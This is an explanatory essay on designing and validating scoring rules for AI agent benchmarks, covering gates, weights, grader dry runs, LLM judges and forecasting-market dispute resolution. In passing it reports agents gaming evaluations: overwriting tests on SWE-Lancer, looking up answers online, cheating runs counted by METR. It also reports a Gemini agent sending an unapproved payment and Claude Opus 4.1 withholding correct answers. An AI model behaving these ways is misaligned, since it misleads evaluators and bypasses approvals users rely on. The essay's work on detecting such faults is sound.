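*OSWorld 2.0* compares the final state of the computer with all of a task's checkpoints, in no fixed order, so an agent can earn full credit by an unexpected route. Its results suggest that partial credit becomes less informative as agents improve. The Claude models and GPT-5.5 all earned between 41% and 55% in mean credit, but their full-pass rates ranged from 8% to 21%. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of them, produced about six times as much output per task as GPT-5.5. Its mean credit was only about five points higher, but its full-pass rate was 20.6%, compared with 13.0%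 for GPT-5.5.

*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that extra computation raises partial credit but not completion. That comparison seems to show the opposite, but it involves two different models, so it can't isolate the effect of computation. On OSWorld 2.0, the full-pass rate distinguishes models better than mean credit does, whereas mean credit was better on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, where most models never got a full pass. But on OSWorld 2.0's longest tasks, which take a person more than 163 minutes, no model in the comparison by task length completed anything, so only partial credit is informative.

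### What a gate costs

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) uses gates throughout a benchmark of 50 banking tasks. Half are single assignments, and in the other half a simulated bank employee supplies information, approves payments and changes instructions during the task. Four models attempted each task eight times, for 1,600 runs in total.

In every assignment, the agent must reach the right main decision and complete the required actions. These two parts carry 50–60% of the points, and failing either sets the score to zero. The score is therefore *G* × *C*, where *G* is 1 if every mandatory part passes and 0 otherwise. In the conversational tasks, *C* is the average of the share of automatic checks passed and the weighted share of rubric criteria passed.

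One task shows why a gate can be necessary. The agent had to divide a partnership's assets, including $40,000 in cash and an unpaid debt of $275 that already belonged to one partner, among three partners. In 15 runs, the agent left the debt out of its calculation. The payments still added up to $40,000, but one partner received $165 too much and the other two received too little. Without a gate, partial credit would have given these runs at least 16% of the points for using the correct asset values, even though those values did not help the two underpaid partners.

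Gates can also give the same score to violations that differ in seriousness. In another task, a Gemini agent had approval to transfer $43,650 and asked for permission to transfer $51,800 instead. It saw that the new request was still pending and sent the larger amount anyway, about three minutes before the manager approved it. In five runs of a loan task, GPT-6.1 Sol paid off a truck loan with the correct sum, $33,953.34, but its approval was for $33,973.81. All six runs scored zero. A bank may want to forbid both kinds of payment, but it is unlikely to consider them equally serious.

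Gates this heavy leave little partial credit. Of the 1,600 runs, 812 scored zero and 658 scored full marks, leaving 130 (8%) in between. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, the middle group was 63% of all runs. A gated score therefore can't replace a record of each part. Among the single assignments, 173 runs reached the right decision but didn't complete the actions, and another 212 did neither. All of them scored zero, but a developer would try to fix the two groups in different ways. They can be told apart because Rupawalla keeps the separate verdicts.

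The 25 conversational tasks show how much a ranking can depend on the measure. The four models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon, and the first two also served as LLM judges.

| Measure | Gemini | Opus | Grok | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one full pass in eight attempts | 19 | 18 | **22** | 14 |
| Tasks with eight full passes in eight attempts | 1 | 2 | 0 | **5** |
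| Full passes in 200 runs | 73 | **88** | 73 | 85 |
| Mean credit, Sol judging | 0.510 | **0.538** | 0.426 | 0.439 |
| Mean credit, Opus judging | **0.571** | 0.566 | 0.422 | 0.465 |

Every model leads on at least one row, so a winner picked from a single row would mainly reflect the choice of row. Grok solved the widest range of tasks but none of them reliably, while Sol was the most consistent. Opus had the most full passes under either judge, but it lost its lead in mean credit to Gemini when Opus was the judge. That lead is only 0.005, and Rupawalla calls all the differences between models on these tasks inconclusive.

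Mean credit can hide how often a model completes the whole task. On a task about seasonal farm funding, Gemini averaged 0.922 over eight attempts without a single full pass, while Opus averaged 0.856 and passed fully four times.

### Who sets the weights, and when

Weights affect the score under every rule except "full pass only". If the booking team gave copying 40% of the points and the other parts 20% each, mean credit would rise from 79% to 81%. If it gave the 40% to the rollback instead, mean credit would fall to 75%. The agent's work is the same in both cases, and the full-pass rate stays at 45%.

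A team can also imitate a gate by combining weights with a threshold. If copying carries 40% of the weight and the threshold is 75%, a run that fails only the copy scores 60% and misses the threshold, while a run that fails any other single part scores 80% and passes. Stating the gate openly is clearer, because readers otherwise have to do the arithmetic to discover that copying is mandatory.

Usually the person who writes the task also sets its weights. In *OSWorld 2.0*, two other people then complete the task and check that the weights are balanced. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used three experts for each of 101 requests to agents that search the web and write long reports. One drafted the criteria, a second revised them with the first, and a third made the final adjustments. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5, and negative weights penalise errors. A weight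 of 4 or 5 means that a report is fundamentally flawed if it doesn't meet the criterion.

However, a report can fail one of those mandatory items and still score well, because they are not gates. Suppose a rubric has two mandatory items worth 5 points each and ten optional ones worth 2 each. A report that misses one mandatory item and meets everything else scores 25 out of 30, or 83%, even though it counts as fundamentally flawed on the rubric's own scale. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that an overall score of 60% could mean either dangerous gaps or a lack of polish. They separate mandatory from optional failures in their analysis, and a team that publishes a weighted score should do the same.

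Penalties raise the same difficulty, because an agent can offset them by earning points elsewhere. A gate is in effect a penalty too large to offset. Rupawalla's program works this way for the single assignments, subtracting the maximum score for each failed mandatory part and raising any negative result to zero.

If a team has old grades but no written weights, it can estimate the weights from the grades. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents a software framework for grading with rubrics, does this for 1,240 student answers to four chemistry questions. Each answer had a total mark from teaching assistants and a verdict on each criterion, so the researchers calculated which weights would best reproduce the totals. For three of the four questions, these weights explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the marks. A team could use this method to find out what its experts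 value, as long as the experts grade whole runs before seeing a formula. The resulting weights would also reproduce any bias in those grades.

The timing matters because people who have seen the results can choose weights that favour the answer they want, perhaps without noticing. *MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fixed its final weights after the main runs. The benchmark has 54 vision tasks in which an agent looks at an image and writes a program that draws, for example, the outline of each object. Some checkpoints test whether the agent recognised roughly what was there, and others test whether its drawing is accurate to the pixel. The late change raised the average weight of the pixel checkpoints from 49% to 70%.

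Every model lost between 1.8 and 6.0 points out of 100. A drop is unsurprising, because all ten models did worse on the pixel checkpoints than on the rough ones. The models' ranking stayed the same. Tang and colleagues disclosed the change and its effect, and they applied the same weights to every model, so there is little reason to suspect that they favoured one. Their main finding, that these models recognise things more easily than they draw them accurately, comes from unweighted scores, so the change doesn't affect it.

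The agents had also seen the original weights, so an agent with limited time could sensibly have spent it on the checkpoints that carried the most points under those weights. As Tang and colleagues point out, the final scores therefore measure the agents against a standard they weren't aiming for. When a team discovers after the runs that its weights are wrong, it should publish the scores under both sets of weights and use the new set for the next batch.

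### Marking a part in degrees

The booking team marks each part as passed or failed, but a part can also earn a fraction of its points. Partial credit causes little disagreement when a program measures the result. Tang and colleagues give full credit for errors up to a stated limit, none for errors beyond a larger limit, and linearly decreasing credit in between. For the migration, a team might give full credit for up to five minutes of downtime and none for ten or more. A seven-minute outage would then earn (10 − 7) / (10 − 5), or 0.6, of the points.

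Any two people would calculate the same 0.6, but someone still has to justify the choice of ten minutes. The booking team chose five minutes as the longest outage it would accept, so it has no reason to reward an outage of seven. It can keep scoring this part as pass or fail and record the length of the outage separately. A benchmark author who wants to track gradual improvement might prefer the sliding scale.

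Graders, whether people or LLMs, agree less when they have to decide what counts as partly done. Sharma and colleagues allowed three verdicts on each criterion: satisfied (1 point), partially satisfied (half a point) and not satisfied (0). They compared the verdicts of three LLM judges with those of human experts, then repeated the comparison with "partially satisfied" counted as "not satisfied". Agreement rose from 0.53–0.57 with three verdicts to 0.72–0.76 with two. Sharma and colleagues concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity without making it easier to tell good reports from bad ones.

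The gain of about 20 points is probably smaller than it looks. Macro F1, the measure of agreement, averages how well the judge's choices match the experts' on each verdict. If all verdicts were equally common, a judge who guessed at random would score about 0.50 with two verdicts and 0.33 with three, so a large part of the gain could come from having fewer options. Merging two verdicts also removes every disagreement between them, even if no one has judged better.

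The stricter marking lowered the scores of the three research agents by 6 to 8 points and left their order unchanged. The half marks therefore seem to have added little in this case, though three agents are too few to settle it. Adding brief examples to a criterion raised agreement by one to three points under two-verdict marking, while having a language model expand the criteria lowered it by about 20.

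Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern in 100 chatbot conversations with reference labels. Their LLM judge matched the label 87% of the time on the one pass-or-fail item, factual accuracy. On four graded items, such as helpfulness, it chose the exact level only 38–58% of the time but was within one level 85–93% of the time. Most of its errors on the graded items would therefore change a score only slightly, whereas an error on a pass-or-fail item adds or removes all of that item's points.

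Factual accuracy may also be easier to judge than helpfulness. The experiment had only one pass-or-fail item, so it can't separate the effect of the format from that of the subject, and Rao and Callison-Burch warn against using it to rank formats. They recommend pass-or-fail marks where a threshold is defensible and graded marks where the levels mean something. One of their sample items grades the clarity of an explanation, with 0 for "unclear", 0.5 for "somewhat clear" and 1 for "very clear".

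For agent tasks, a writer can often split a part into separate items instead of allowing a half mark. "The rollback partly works" might mean that the script restores the data but needs a manual restart. Two items, one for restoring the data and one for needing no manual restart, would record this, and a grader could check each with a yes or no. Half marks make more sense for qualities such as clarity, which don't divide into separate facts.

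The scoring rule also needs to cover parts that nobody can judge. Rao and Callison-Burch's software lets a judge answer "cannot assess" and offers several ways to count that answer, including skipping the part, giving it zero or awarding partial credit. Suppose both downtime logs are missing from a migration that passed its other three parts. The run scores 100% if the team skips downtime and 75% if it gives downtime zero. Skipping would give a perfect score to a run whose downtime nobody could check, so the booking team shouldn't count such a run as a full pass.

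## Testing the criteria before they are used

Every scoring rule takes the verdicts on the parts as given, so a wrong verdict enters the score uncorrected. The criteria may fail work that does what the user wanted, or pass work that doesn't. A team can check for both errors before it tests any agent by grading work whose quality it already knows.

### Good work that fails and bad work that passes

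The two errors rarely cancel out. Suppose the criteria wrongly fail 10% of good runs and wrongly pass 10% of bad ones. The effect depends on how good the agent is:

| True success rate | Measured success rate | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 82% | 1% |

Wrong passes inflate the scores of weak agents, while wrong failures lower the scores of strong ones. A benchmark can therefore seem sound for a year and then become misleading as agents improve, even if nobody changes it.

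SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents add features to existing software, may be such a case. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of these tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 for closer review. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

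Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so good work failed. Other tests covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete work passed. The engineers judged low coverage to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agent-led review put the figure at only 4.1%.

The best model failed 19.7% of the tasks, but the engineers considered 34.1% broken, so it must have passed at least 14% of the tasks even though they were considered broken. On those tasks, it may have done incomplete work that the tests didn't catch, guessed an unstated detail or remembered the published solution. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after the audit.

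### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

A wrong result can come from the grader or from the task itself, and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist by Zhu and colleagues has a section on each. Outcome validity concerns the grader and means that a positive verdict indicates success. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure. A third section covers how benchmark authors report their results.

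To write the checklist, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won awards at academic conferences. They then assessed ten benchmarks in detail. The same number lacked task validity as lacked outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in their reporting.

τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed under the airline's rules. The agent should refuse, but the grader only checks that the database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes. A do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

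A better test would pair each impossible request with a nearly identical possible one and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. If the test only required the agent to tell the customer no, an agent that refuses every request would still pass.

The other faults that Zhu and colleagues measured run in both directions:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests, even though they are in a password-protected archive | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
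| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout in memory | Scores about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release, breaking 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |

Zhu and colleagues repaired CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. In one type of attack, the agent makes the database pause and learns something from the delay. The grader only checked the database's log for the command SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query. This fault inflated scores by 32.5%. In another type, the agent had to make the website contact a forbidden server, but it could pass by contacting the server itself. Preventing this lowered success rates by 10%.

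τ-bench's airline tasks were still in use when Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks. They found a separate fault, a data leak in a program for running agents on those tasks, and had to discard its results.

### A dry run of the migration

The booking team didn't test its criteria before the first 100 runs, so it does this before the next batch. A dry run needs no agent, only some prepared results and the graders that will judge the real ones:

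1. Grade a run in which nothing happens.
2. Grade a reference solution, which a person has completed and checked.
3. Grade several near-misses, each made by breaking one part of the reference solution.
4. Grade a valid solution that the authors of the criteria didn't have in mind.

The idle run and the near-misses can reveal bad work that passes, while the reference solution and the unexpected one can reveal good work that fails. The team writes down the verdict it expects on each part before grading anything, because a surprising verdict is easy to rationalize after seeing it.

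| Prepared result | Expected verdict | Actual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | No part passes | Tests and downtime pass, 50% credit |
| Nothing happens, but there is an empty rollback script | No part passes | Only records fails, 75% credit |
| An engineer's migration | All pass | All pass |
| The same, with one record missing | Only records fails | Only records fails |
| The same, with cancellations broken | Only tests fails | Only tests fails |
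| The same, but for six minutes the page loads and bookings fail | Only downtime fails | All pass |
| The same, with an empty rollback script | Only rollback fails | All pass |
| The same, with the records in a different order | All pass | Only records fails |

The idle run earns half the points by leaving the old service alone. Adding an empty file as the rollback script raises this to three quarters, which is a success if the threshold is three parts in four. The empty script passes because the rollback check compares the data after the script has run with the data before the migration, and the two match if nobody has moved the data.

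The same fault affects finished migrations. A complete copy has the same checksum as the original by design, so the check gives the same result whether the service has gone back to the old database or is still using the new one. The team's earlier counts stand only because none of the 60 rollback scripts that passed in the first batch happened to be empty.

The last row is an error in the other direction. The checksum depends on the order of the records, so a complete copy sorted by date fails. The team repairs all four parts:

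| Part | Repair |
|---|---|
| Records | The team's script sorts both sets of records before computing the checksums |
| Tests | The tests must pass with the service reading from the new database |
| Downtime | The service must have switched databases, and the monitor makes test bookings as well as loading the page |
| Rollback | The grader runs the script with the service on the new database, disconnects the new server, and checks that the service works with the old data |

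An idle run now scores zero, with or without an empty script. Making the copy a gate would have had the same effect, but it would also have given zero to a migration that lost a single record. The new wording requires only that the service has switched, so such a migration keeps the credit for its other three parts.

The team then repeats the whole dry run, because a repair can introduce a new fault. In this case, the new fault is that each test booking adds a record, so the old and new data no longer match and the engineer's migration fails. The team moves the test bookings to a separate account that the checksums exclude.

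The team would also benefit from preparing a run that cheats, for example by replacing the tests with ones that always pass, as agents could on SWE-Lancer. It then has to decide how to score cheating before it knows which agent the decision will favor. That decision can matter more than any other part of the criteria. According to eWeek (2026), METR estimated the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle at 11.3 hours if attempts with cheating counted as failures. If they counted as successes, the estimate was more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range where METR considers its test reliable.

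### Checking the graders of a whole benchmark

A benchmark with dozens of graders needs to automate these checks. Tang and colleagues did so for all 54 of MarrBench's drawing tasks. They had reference programs for the 40 tasks with computer-generated images, and every one scored 100. Empty outputs scored 0.

MarrBench also graded lazy outputs, drawings made without any attention to the image. These are harder to grade than empty outputs because they can be partly right by accident. If a task is to mark the edges of objects, for instance, a drawing that marks every pixel will include every edge, so MarrBench reduces the credit for finding edges when many of the marks are wrong. Lazy outputs averaged 0.6 points out of 100, and the highest got 6.2.

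To test near-misses, Tang and colleagues damaged outputs in 66 controlled ways and recorded which checkpoints lost points. The checkpoints that each change was meant to affect accounted for 78.6% of the lost points. Losses at other checkpoints aren't necessarily a fault, since one misplaced object can spoil several measurements, but a developer who uses the checkpoints to diagnose an agent should expect some overlap.

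The checks found 12 defects in the graders, instructions and accompanying data, and Tang and colleagues fixed them all before the main runs. In one task the agent had to work out the order of video frames, but the list of file names partly revealed it. That hint was worth 28.9 points, and five of the ten models later averaged less than that over the whole benchmark.

LLM judges also need to be tested before they are used. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) gave each of their judges 30 invented items, half clearly good and half clearly bad. To pass, a judge had to rank no bad item above its good counterpart, tie at most one pair, and return its verdicts in a readable format. One model failed the format check and was dropped from the panel, although the fault turned out to be in the provider's batch-processing system.

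Such a test catches a judge that doesn't work at all, but clearly bad items can't show whether the judge detects failures that look like success. If the booking team used an LLM to read the migration's logs, it should test the LLM on such failures. For example, the copy might be complete while the service still reads from the old database, or a rollback script might print "restored" without restoring anything.

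A dry run can find only the faults that someone thinks of preparing. Real agents behave in ways that nobody planned for, so the next step is to run a few and read their logs. With the help of a language model, Kapoor and colleagues found agents that looked up a benchmark's answers online and agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. They also found that AssistantBench's instruction not to guess caused some models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, to fail by withholding correct answers when they weren't sure they had enough evidence. They discovered the leak in the τ-bench program only after expensive runs, which is a good reason to read the logs of the first ten runs before paying for more.

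### Agreement between judges

Han and Kim tested whether clarifying a criterion's wording until several LLM judges agree on it also brings the judges closer to human graders. Their panel had five models from three companies. They used three sets of material that people had already graded: news summaries, medical conversations and general chat.

Han and Kim split each rubric into smaller criteria and had the judges apply them to a sample of items. A language model then rewrote the criteria that caused the most disagreement. As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of criteria chosen at random from the rest, to help distinguish the effect of targeting disagreement from the effect of rewriting in general. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses in advance and collected 129,770 judgements.

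On the news summaries, clarifying criteria raised agreement among the judges by 0.069, from about 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rewriting random criteria produced almost none of this gain. But the judges' agreement with the human experts didn't improve. It changed by −0.007 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021, so any real benefit is probably small.

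On the other two sets, the judges' agreement with one another didn't rise by 0.05, the smallest effect Han and Kim had set out to count, and their agreement with people didn't clearly change. On all three sets, the judges were slightly further from the human graders after the disputed criteria were clarified than after the random rewrites, though each difference could be due to chance.

A likely explanation is that a vague criterion has several readings and the rewrite keeps only one, which all the judges then follow whether or not the human graders had it in mind. The comparison is a little unfair to the procedure, because the human graders used the original wording and might have agreed with the clarified version if they had seen it. The experiment also used short texts, and judges may have less room for interpretation when they can inspect files and databases.

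Even so, the result limits what a team can conclude from a panel of models. Anthropic's check with two experts is useful because each expert knows what the work is for. If five models agree that a migration had four minutes of downtime, they may all be counting only the time when the page didn't load. Asking a sixth model probably wouldn't reveal this, but the team would see it by comparing the models' verdicts with an engineer's on a few dozen runs.

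### Passing the tests and being acceptable

Programmed tests, too, can be perfectly consistent and still measure less than the user wants. METR has compared them with human review twice.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and found that all 15 needed further work before the projects could use them.

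All four of those submissions lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation and three had formatting faults, while only one had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make such a submission acceptable, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. The sample is very small, and the reviewers didn't work on these projects.

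The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), fixed both weaknesses. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change, and METR told them to overlook missing tests because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

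The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, all of which the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. This check tested human graders with known solutions, as the dry run does with a reference solution, and it showed that their verdicts were quite noisy. METR adjusted for this by dividing the acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time scored 50%.

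After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24 percentage points lower on average than under the automated tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. Valid work seems to fail the tests only rarely on this benchmark. When maintainers looked at changes that had failed, they found valid work on only one of 27 issues.

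Not all of these rejections count against the tests. Some changes failed to fix the reported fault or broke other code, and tests that pass such a change are inadequate. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. SWE-bench Verified isn't presented as a measure of code quality, so it is a mistake to read its score as the share of issues an agent can handle without a developer's help. METR makes a similar point, and adds that agents might do much better with clearer instructions or a chance to respond to feedback, which human developers normally get.

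Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* points out that the stricter standard cuts the length of task at which the models succeed half the time from 50 minutes to 8, and questions whether acceptance rates have improved at all. METR did find slower improvement under human review, but calls the evidence weak. The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since reported fast progress in the abilities that matter for AI research, so the gap between the two standards may be different for current models.

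The booking team can make the same comparison with little effort. It asks the engineer who would maintain the new database to review some runs that passed all four parts, mixed with a few failed runs and one migration by a colleague, without saying which is which. If the engineer rejects a passing run, the team may have forgotten to write down a fifth part.

If the engineer reviews ten passing runs and accepts them all, up to 26% of all passing runs could still be unacceptable, at 95% confidence. Accepting all 45 full passes from the first batch would lower that limit to about 6%.

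## Settling doubtful and disputed results

Good drafting and a dry run reduce the number of doubtful results, but some will remain because a log goes missing, two engineers read a condition differently, or a run ends in a way nobody foresaw. Someone then has to decide what to record, and others will trust the decision more if the procedure existed before the result. Among forecasting platforms, Metaculus leaves the decision to its staff, while Polymarket lets anyone propose a result and settles persistent disputes by a vote.

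### How Metaculus resolves a question

According to Metaculus, its administrators work roughly as follows:

1. They compare what happened with the written criteria, and follow any reasonable reading that clearly fits.
2. If a named source has closed or become inadequate, they try to replace it with an equivalent, unless the question rules this out.
3. If neither yes nor no is justified, they resolve the question as ambiguous or annul it, and nobody gets a score.
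4. If they later find that a resolution was wrong given the information available at the time, they may resolve the question again.

Some questions include rules for correcting their resolution later. For example, a question about an election can resolve on the first reported result, so that forecasters get their scores quickly, and resolve again if the final count differs.

Questions are usually annulled because the criteria left out a case or an assumption failed. A less obvious reason is that the question could not realistically resolve to no. If a question can only resolve to yes or be annulled, a forecaster can safely answer 99%, because the forecast is scored only if the answer is yes. An agent task has the same fault if its graders can confirm a success but call every other run invalid.

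Metaculus requires stronger evidence for complaints about unclear criteria if nobody raised the problem while the question was open. This seems sensible, because otherwise a forecaster could notice a fault, say nothing, and complain only after losing.

### How Polymarket settles a market

Polymarket relies on UMA, a separate blockchain system for establishing facts. The procedure that Polymarket describes has up to five steps:

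1. Someone proposes a result and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the result stands.
3. A first dispute resets the process, and someone makes a new proposal.
4. If someone disputes that one too, both sides can submit evidence during a debate of 24 to 48 hours.
5. People who hold UMA's digital token vote on the result, which takes about another 48 hours.

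A proposer whose result stands gets the bond back with a reward. Polymarket warns its users that anyone who proposes a wrong result, or proposes too early, loses the whole bond.

Disputes are rare on Polymarket. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) reconstructed the history of 185,550 questions from blockchain records and found 1,604 disputes across 159,447 proposals, or about one per hundred. After a reset, the median wait for a new proposal was between 5 and 48 minutes, depending on the version of the system.

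This doesn't mean 99% of the results are right. A mistake in a small market may go unchallenged because nobody has enough at stake to risk $750.

Token holders' votes have also caused trouble in large markets. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a market with over $200 million in trades on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, and others objected that the pieces didn't match or that he wore no tie. Traders disputed both a yes result and a no result, and the token holders voted no.

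Many traders then complained that the vote was subjective and that a few large holders controlled it. UMA's co-founder denied any manipulation. Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, also warn that concentrated voting power can influence results. But even if voting power had been spread evenly, voters would have had to invent a definition of "suit" after people had bet on the word.

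### Clarifying the rules after the start

Polymarket sometimes tries to prevent such a dispute by adding "Additional context" to a market's rules after trading has begun. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 clarifications by the questions' creators, fewer than one per hundred questions. Most came before any formal dispute. Nechepurenko also paired clarifications with the requests for a result that they affected. In 83% of the 1,711 pairs, the clarification came after the request was made but before anyone had proposed an answer.

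By the time a clarification is issued, people may already have bet on the old wording. Suppose a trader pays 60 cents for a "yes" share because the rules seem to allow a broad reading. The clarification adopts the narrow reading, and the price drops to 20 cents. The trader has lost 40 cents and someone who bet "no" has gained, although only the wording has changed. Leaving the wording vague can be just as unfair, because the same loss then comes at resolution, when nobody can react to it.

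Forecasters on Metaculus can revise their forecasts without penalty, so an early clarification does them little harm. Metaculus considers a clarification most appropriate when the question opened recently, when its criteria contradict each other, or when the new text fills a gap without substantially changing the meaning. In many other cases it prefers to annul the question.

An agent that has finished its run can't respond to a clarification. If the booking team allowed five minutes of downtime, the agent may have chosen a slow, careful copy that used four. Cutting the limit to two minutes afterwards would fail a run that did what the team asked, so a new requirement should apply only to later runs. The team can still choose between two readings of a vague condition after a run, but preferably whoever chooses should not know which runs would benefit.

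### Questions that language models write and resolve

Careful resolution takes a lot of staff time. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models with web access could both draft and resolve forecasting questions.

Agents turned 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, into 14,073 questions with precise criteria. Other agents then checked each question. In one check, they rated only whether the question could be resolved without ambiguity, using the scale "bad", "meh", "good" and "great". To pass, a question needed a "great" on this check and the top rating both for quality and for whether an agent would be able to find the answer. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions remained, about 11% of the drafts.

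The checks missed some flawed questions. Expert forecasters reviewed 149 of the generated questions and accepted 112. They considered 25 trivial or uninteresting and 12 (8%) ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

In January 2026, three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro resolved the questions. They disagreed on 131, and for those an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 served as a tiebreaker. The final results were 436 yes, 1,058 no and 5 annulled. An expert also resolved a random sample of 100 by hand:

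| | Found in 100 questions | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that needed annulment | 3 | 3.9% | 1.1% to 8.4% |
| Wrong results from the agents | 4 | 4.9% | 1.6% to 9.8% |

The estimates are slightly above the counts because the method starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. Of the four wrong results, one was a yes that should have been a no, one was a no that should have been a yes, and two were questions that the agents should have annulled.

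Bosse and colleagues compare their 3.9% with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus and conclude that their system matches or exceeds human question writers. "Matches" seems fair, but the evidence doesn't support "exceeds", because the interval includes 8% and the estimate rests on three questions. Their questions also ran for less than three months, while many Metaculus questions run for years, which leaves more time for an assumption to fail.

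The agents rarely annulled questions, which is more worrying for anyone who uses an LLM judge. If 3.9% of all questions needed annulment, the system should have annulled about 58 instead of 5. The Gemini agents on their own would have annulled none.

One question was whether the US transport department would list certain road safety grants on its website between two dates. The Gemini agent found a "last updated" date inside the period on the current page and gave an answer. Depending on its instructions, Opus either recognised that it couldn't verify the answer or found archived copies of the page from the right period.

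The agents also tended to treat a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. That works for an American attack on Greenland, which every newspaper would report, but not for five new names on a sanctions list. A judge checking a migration could likewise pass the downtime part because it found no outage in the logs, when the log that would record one is missing. The team can test for this in a dry run by deleting the evidence for one part and checking whether the judge marks that part as undetermined.

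Checking by hand took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance. At that rate, all 1,499 questions would take about 325 hours, so most teams will want to automate the clear cases and check only the rest by hand.

Bosse and colleagues also used the questions to compare forecasters. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179. A constant forecast of 29%, the share of questions that resolved to yes, would have scored about 0.207.

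For 500 of the questions, an agent wrote three to five subquestions each, and GPT-5 researched and forecast every subquestion. Gemini 3 Pro was then given all this material and made the final forecast. Its score improved from 0.141 without the subquestions to 0.132 with them, and the version with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of random resamples of the data.

This suggests that splitting a question into subquestions can help a forecaster even when the original question is kept whole. But the subquestions brought extra research, done two days after the original work, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the splitting itself.

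### Language models as arbiters

Wen and colleagues tested language models on harder cases, Polymarket disputes that reached a final result. They gave 259 of these disputes to five models with web search and asked each model three times how the market should resolve. The majority answer matched UMA's result 89.6% of the time for DeepSeek V3.1, 89.2% for Qwen Max, 88.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 78.4% for GPT-4o and 71.4% for GPT-4o's search version.

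These figures measure agreement with UMA, not correctness. A model that voted "no" on Zelenskyy's suit would count as correct even if the outfit was a suit. The models were told to use only information from before the decision, but nothing else stopped them from finding the published result. Wen and colleagues don't say how many of the 259 markets resolved to "no", so it is unclear how well a model would do by always answering "no".

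The models were much worse at predicting disputes. Given the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had led to a dispute, the best model classified 57% of them correctly, against 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues infer that the clarity of the wording isn't decisive in disputes. Another explanation is that these models are poor at spotting unclear wording, as LLM judges were at finding faults in medical rubrics. A team therefore shouldn't take a model's approval of its criteria as a sign that no dispute will follow.

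If one model can be wrong, a panel seems safer, but how the panel works matters. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, had three smaller models resolve 1,189 Kalshi questions from the same evidence:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Separate votes, weighted by each model's confidence | 83.4% |
| Debate, after which models could change their answers | About 76% |

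Voting gained only one point because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Debate made the results worse, which Kota attributes to confident models persuading others to abandon correct answers.

Agreement was more useful for sorting the questions. All three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and on those they were right 97.9% of the time. On the rest, the weighted vote must have been right only about 71% of the time, and Kota recommends sending those questions to people.

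A team could grade agent runs the same way, by collecting independent verdicts first and having a person settle any disagreement. It should still check a sample of the unanimous verdicts, since 2% of them were wrong even here.

### When one part cannot be judged

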